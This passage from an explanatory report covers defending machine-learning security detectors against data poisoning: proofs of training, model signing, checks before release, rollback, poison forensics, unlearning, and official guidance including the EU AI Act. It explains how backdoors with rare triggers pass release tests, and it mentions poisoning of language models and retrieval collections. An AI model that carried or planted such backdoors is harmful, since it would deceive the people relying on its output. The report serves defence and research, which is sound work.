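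Much of the work is checking long sums, since each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum. A method called sumcheck checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds of random questions. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds, and a false claim has almost no chance of passing them all. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table agreed in advance.

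Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow because it has to account for every intermediate value in the computation and uses a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning update of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The job fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes only because the program handles one layer at a time.

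*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presents an early practical system for logistic regression. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extends these proofs to a neural network with 10 million parameters. Its system, Kaizen, combines the proofs for successive updates so that the final proof stays the same size however long training lasts.

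*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models with 13 billion parameters by proving only a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computation, in which a small added component changes and the original model stays fixed. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) applies proofs to XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many decision trees. *ZKBoost* is the closest to a typical security detector because it handles decisions between two classes, and the Windows malware detector that Severi and colleagues attacked was also made of decision trees.

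| System | Tested on | Time to produce the proof | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression on 262,144 records | Under 10 minutes, plus about an hour of preparation | The whole training run |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Neural network, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per update | All updates so far |
| Liao and colleagues | Language models, up to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes per update | Each fine-tuning update |
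| Melissaris and colleagues | 100 decision trees, three datasets | 19 to 53 minutes | The whole training run |

These systems differ in hardware and security choices, so their times are only roughly comparable. In the fine-tuning result from Xia and colleagues, proving an update took about a thousand times as long as the update itself. At four minutes each, 1,000 updates would take nearly three days to prove. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes that are substantially harder to produce than proofs that a finished model gave a certain answer.

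The decision-tree system is fast enough for a detector that a company retrains once a week. The largest of its three datasets had only about 50,000 records, but proving time grew slowly as the number of records increased. The proof requires a live exchange between the developer and an auditor, and it convinces only that auditor. In the tests, the two sent each other 52 to 154 gigabytes. The developer also has to use a slightly modified version of XGBoost, whose accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the original.

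*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the heavy computation of proving each update by proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. The developer then proves how well the committed model does on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof doesn't show which data the model learned from, so a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger.

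Even a proof of the whole training run only shows that the developer followed the declared procedure. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that correct training on biased data still produces a biased model, and that a developer who can choose the random seed may use it to bias the result. For certain simple models, its method instead proves that the trained model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This deals with the choice of seed, but if the data are poisoned, the best possible model may still be poisoned too.

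A proof can also enforce rules about the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer swaps in an example that the declared policy doesn't allow. An email provider could use such a proof to show that it trained only on votes from accounts more than a year old, but the spammer's stolen accounts might all be that old.

### Signing in practice

Developers have begun to sign finished models, which is much easier than proving how they trained them. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) announced the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, whose contributors work at companies including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Red Hat. The format covers models of any type and size, and signers can use ordinary key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, a service for signing software.

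The signing tool hashes every file in a model and writes the hashes and file names into a list called a manifest, which the developer then signs. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest can also include details such as the dataset and hardware used. Signatures made through Sigstore go into a public log called Rekor, according to hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, a personal tutorial. OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when somebody uploads it to a public collection, deploys it or builds another model from it.

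A signed manifest would reveal that an intruder had edited a few of a detector's neurons after the developer signed the model. It wouldn't reveal poisoned training data, because the developer would sign the poisoned model in good faith. If the manifest names a dataset, that too is only the signer's claim.

Standards for datasets are less advanced. In April 2025, Google's future goals included dataset signatures and tamper-proof records that people and machines can read (Google, 2025). A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, showed how to extend the model-signing format to datasets and record everything in one manifest. The speakers proposed combining this with model cards, which describe a model and its intended uses, and with SLSA, a framework for recording how people build software. A company that discovered a poisoned dataset could then search for every model trained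 on it.

Many companies back these tools, but there is much less evidence that people use them. A company can contribute to a specification without signing its own models, and a signature only protects people who check it. Sigstore released *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) in October, six months after announcing version 1.0, and the package index still labelled it as alpha software.

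## Checks before release, recovery and official requirements

A valid signature on a new version of a detector shows who signed it but not how well it works, so its owner still has to test it before release. Bursztein recommends several checks, and an email provider that retrains its spam filter every week could use them in this order:

1. Test the new version on a curated set of spam and legitimate mail that people have checked and that training never uses.
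2. Run the old and new versions on the same past mail and examine where they disagree.
3. Run the new version silently on live mail, recording its decisions while the old version stays in charge.
4. Let the new version decide for a small share of users.
5. Return to the old version if errors exceed a limit set in advance.

### What each check reveals

Testing on a curated set shows whether the detector has become worse at detecting something it should already detect, but an average score can hide a serious decline on one class of attack. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) cites a study by Paphitis and colleagues of intrusion detectors for power grids. Wrong labels on 10% to 20% of one class of attack made the detectors much worse at recognizing that class but barely changed their overall accuracy.

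A new version of a malware detector can get much worse at catching one kind of malware while its overall accuracy barely changes. Suppose a test set has 10,000 files, 100 of them from one ransomware family. If the old version misses two of the 100 and the new version misses 60, overall accuracy falls by only 0.58 percentage points. The company therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of threat.

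Comparing two versions of a filter message by message reveals changes that don't show up in the totals. Both versions may mark 300,000 of a million messages as spam, even though the new one blocks 900 messages that the old one let through and lets through 900 that the old one blocked. If 200 of the newly blocked messages come from one company, somebody may be trying to block that company's mail. Comparing only with last week's version can miss gradual poisoning, so it helps to include a version from several months ago.

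A silent trial, also called a dark launch, tests the detector on mail too recent to be in any test set, with no risk to users. However, users don't see the detector's decisions, so they can't correct them. A limited release lets users report the mistakes they notice. Some accounts in that release may belong to the attacker, so their reports need the same limits as other votes.

The error limit for stopping a release has to allow for chance. If the old filter wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 1,000 and the limited release covers 20,000 legitimate messages, the provider should expect about 20 errors from a new version that is no worse. If the provider stops the release at 35 errors, it will stop such a version less than once in 500 releases, and a version with twice the error rate about 80% of the time. An attack on one shop's order confirmations might add only five errors, which would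 rarely be enough to stop the release.

### Protecting the test set

The curated test set helps decide which versions a company releases, so an attacker who can edit it can help a poisoned version pass. If the attacker puts the same wrong labels in both the training data and the test set, the poisoned detector will score well and a clean one may fail. An attacker who can only read the test set can design poison that doesn't change the detector's results on those examples.

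The test examples also have to stay out of training, because a detector that has memorized them may score well but perform poorly on new mail. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends training, development and evaluation sets that don't overlap. Checking only for identical files can miss overlap, because the same spam may appear in both sets with a different recipient's name. The guidance suggests fuzzy matching and clustering to find such near-duplicates within training data, and a company could use the same methods to compare its training and test sets.

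A curated set also goes out of date as threats change. People should check any additions and preferably take them from a different source than the training data, which may contain planted messages. Keeping part of the set unchanged lets the company compare versions over a longer time.

### Why a backdoor can pass every check

A backdoored detector can pass all these checks if none of the test items contains the trigger. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) explains that defenders often don't have access to the trigger. The attacker can wait until the full release before sending anything that contains the trigger.

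Any effect a backdoor has on accuracy with ordinary files may be too small to distinguish from normal variation between versions, as with Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor. Testing more ordinary files wouldn't help, because files without the trigger don't activate the backdoor. A defender also can't try every possible trigger, since seventeen features with ten possible values each already have 10<sup>17</sup> combinations.

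### Freezing learning and finding a trusted version

Once a company suspects poisoning, it should stop the detector from learning, since another update could train it on more poisoned data. The detector can keep working in the meantime. The company also needs to save the training data, the model and the input that exposed the problem before routine deletion removes them. Bursztein advises companies to develop and test a recovery process in advance, including controls to delay or halt processing while engineers investigate.

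If the company has kept every weekly version, it can run the input that exposed the problem through the old ones. With 52 versions, it needs at most six tests to find the first one that got the answer wrong, by repeatedly halving the range. This works only if every later version also gets it wrong.

An earlier version may still contain poison. The doctored files that Eugene Kaspersky described were in his company's database for some time before they caused visible errors. Planted examples can likewise accumulate until there are enough to change a verdict. The company therefore has to find out when the first harmful example arrived, which may be well before the first wrong answer.

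### What rollback discards

Rolling back to an old version also removes what the detector has since learned from unpoisoned data. The NSA guidance gives new types of malware as an example of a change that makes a detector outdated. Suppose a poisoned detector misses 200 malicious files a week that carry a trigger. The version from eight weeks ago would catch them, but it would miss 3,000 files a week from malware families that have appeared since.

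One compromise is to run both versions and block a file if either flags it. The old version catches files with the trigger, and the new one catches recent malware. However, users then get false positives from both. It also doesn't help against an attack that causes false positives, because the poisoned version would keep blocking the same legitimate files.

A company with detailed training records can restore the checkpoint from just before the attack and repeat the affected part of training with clean data, as *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes. The resulting model is equivalent to the one training would have produced without the attack.

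The number of batches to repeat is the number of affected epochs, or passes through the data, multiplied by the number of batches in each. If an attack affected ten epochs of 500 batches, the company would have to repeat 5,000 batches. If training continued after the attack, the company would have to repeat the later batches too, because each later update started from a poisoned model. The paper uses this method as an ideal for judging methods that need less computation. The method works only if the company knows when the attack began and can replace the poisoned data.

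### Tracing an error to its training examples

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to find the training examples responsible for a particular error. It examines groups, because poisoning usually depends on many examples that each have little effect alone. The method works as follows:

1. For each training example, estimate how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot it.
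2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Briefly retrain the model to forget one cluster while remembering the rest. Do the same for the other cluster.
4. If forgetting a cluster doesn't weaken the attack, treat that cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Repeat the process on the remaining examples until no more innocent clusters can be found.

To "forget" an example, the model learns to give every possible answer an equal probability. The test in step 4 is

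$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \geq \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

Here $x_a$ is the input that exposed the attack and $y_a$ is the wrong answer the model gave. $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ is the model after forgetting a cluster, and the loss $\ell$ is low when a model is confident in the wrong answer. In one image test, the average loss was 0.09 at first (about 91% confidence in the wrong answer), 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster (about 98%) and 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one (about 0.1%).

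The researchers tested the method on Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor, using EMBER's training set. On average, 99.2% of the files it flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it found 98.2% of all the poisoned files (its recall). The search took 58 minutes on a computer with one graphics processor. Across nine tests, most of them on images, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%.

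If an attacker planted 6,000 files, a method with those malware results would find 5,892 of them, miss 108 and wrongly flag about 48 clean files. The missed files may contribute less to the attack than typical poisoned files. In one of the image tests, removing the poisoned examples that the method had missed lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples lowered it by 1.02%.

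Attackers can try to hide from the search, for example by making poisoned examples resemble harmless ones. In one test, this lowered the search's precision from 99.5% to 95.9%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.5% to 28%. The search still worked well in that test, but the team didn't try these disguises on the malware backdoor.

The search needs the model, all its training data and the exact input that caused the error. It can't begin if nobody notices that the detector missed something. It also traces only the attack behind that error, so other backdoors may remain.

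Some errors aren't caused by poisoning. An attacker may have disguised an ordinary malicious file, or the detector may simply have made a mistake. The method classifies an error as unrelated to poisoning if it can't set aside either cluster in the first round. In tests, it correctly classified all 2,000 disguised inputs and all 500 ordinary errors.

Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft an error that makes the search point to an innocent data supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. The company also needs reliable records of where each example came from, since the search identifies files but not the people who supplied them.

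Later researchers have applied the idea to other systems. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the computers that poisoned a shared model. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents one for finding false documents in a collection that a language model retrieves information from. In tests of three attacks on three datasets, this second method was more than 97.4% accurate and missed fewer than 3.2% of the poisoned texts.

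### Removing the examples from a trained model

Once a company has identified the poisoned examples, the sure way to remove their effect is to retrain the model from scratch without them, but this can be expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning methods are designed to get a similar result with much less computation.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods. They gave each method the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The next table shows results for a ten-class image classifier. Poisoned examples made up 2.5% of its training data and were meant to lower its overall accuracy.

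| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean examples | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new model to imitate the old one selectively | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reverse the updates from the poisoned examples | 10.0% |
| Retrain the whole model without the poison | 89.2% |

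Continuing to train on clean data came close to full retraining, while reversing the updates left the classifier no better than random guessing. But continued training typically failed against targeted poisoning, even when the model's general accuracy was good, so an operator who measured only accuracy could wrongly think the repair had worked.

The results also varied between tasks. Reversing updates helped against targeted poisoning of the image classifier but worked less well on GPT-2, which the team trained to judge film reviews. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison as well as full retraining did.

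Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect may take more computation than the method allows. They also move it in a different direction from clean data, so further training on clean data may not move it back. Experiments with simpler models supported both explanations. The second would help explain why some backdoors survive training on clean data.

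Later research has made some progress but found no general solution. *MUBox* (2025) reports that unlearning could remove poison, but that its success varies greatly with the attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* tries to reconstruct the trigger, then removes the model's response to it. It did 3% to 7% better than earlier methods on image backdoors. *Position* (2026) takes up the finding by Pawelczyk and colleagues and argues that poisoning is a particularly useful test of unlearning because it measures whether the model's behaviour has changed.

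Developers can also train a model so that removing data later takes less computation. In a design called SISA, the developer divides the data into groups and trains a separate model on each, much as in Levine and Feizi's voting defence. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model for its group. *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) adapts this idea to intrusion detectors made of decision trees.

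Grouping saves a lot of work when there are few examples to remove. With 250 groups, removing 40 examples means retraining at most 40 models, or 16% of them. But if an attacker has planted 6,000 files and they are spread at random, each group will contain about 24 of them, and the company will have to retrain all 250 models.

All these methods depend on finding the poison first. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* considers what to do when a company has found only a small part of it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains that full retraining isn't the gold standard in that case, because unidentified poison may remain in the data. If investigators find 600 of 1,000 planted documents, the remaining 400 exceed the 250 that were enough to backdoor language models in the experiments by Anthropic and its partners.

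An attacker can also exploit the removal process. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes planted data that have little effect until the attacker gets some of them removed. *Hard to Forget* describes poisoned data designed to make removal requests trigger expensive retraining. A company should therefore test a repaired detector as thoroughly as any other new version.

### Advice from security agencies

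Most official advice on poisoning is voluntary. The NSA's May 2025 guidance offers best practices and creates no legal duties. It recommends recording where data came from, hashing and signing the data, controlling access and removing suspicious examples before every training run. If a database fails its signature check, the guidance advises the company to abort training and audit the data. It also recommends new validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model.

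This advice covers tampering with stored data much better than it covers attacks through ordinary use, as the following table shows.

| Attack route | Relevant advice | What the advice leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| False reports and votes | Validate the model when user feedback enters | How to handle fake or stolen accounts |
| Attack messages with correct labels | Remove unusual examples | Messages that look ordinary |
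| Gradual changes to a baseline | Monitor performance and inputs | How to tell a patient attack from honest change |
| Attacks during the first learning window | Use reliable sources | How to get a clean baseline from live traffic |
| Planted samples with a trigger | Filter the data and combine several models | How to test for an unknown trigger |
| Tampering with stored data | Use hashes, signatures and access controls | Insiders who have permission to make changes |

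The advice on gradual change could mislead an operator. According to the guidance, slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack. That may be true on average, but gradual poisoning, such as Rubinstein and colleagues' attack on a backbone network, is designed to look like drift.

When there are few poisoned examples, the guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber them, but this does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

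ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard for AI security in general. An earlier version from April 2025 had 13 principles and 72 provisions, covering a system from design to end of life, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The standard treats data poisoning as a risk specific to AI, as Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* reports.

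Despite the word "requirements" in its title, a company doesn't have to follow the standard unless a law or a contract, such as one with a customer, requires it. The entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main legal requirement on poisoning applies only to "high-risk" systems. Article 15(5) requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the security measures must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data and model poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe a particular filter, test or recovery method.

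Many of the detectors described here probably fall outside this rule. The Act classifies some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but under Recital 55 of the version adopted in 2024, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties themselves. Still, this one is strong evidence that an ordinary malware classifier or network intrusion detector doesn't become high-risk just because it protects a power company.

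A detector could still be high-risk for other reasons. The Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, so a tool that scores employees on their downloads might qualify, depending on its intended purpose. A detector that also controls a plant's physical safety equipment wouldn't be used solely for cybersecurity, so the recital wouldn't exclude it.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the postponed start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products under existing EU safety laws.

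Article 15 also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement could apply to a detector that learns from its own mistaken decisions, but it doesn't directly address a crowd of users who submit false reports.

It is also unclear how far Article 15(5) covers attacks that need no break-in. A spammer who sends mail to a public address, or a registered user who casts a false vote, uses the service in a way its owner permits. A court might still decide that the intention to corrupt the detector makes the attempt unauthorized. A dishonest employee raises a different problem because they may not be a third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal challenges and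 shortcomings in Article 15.
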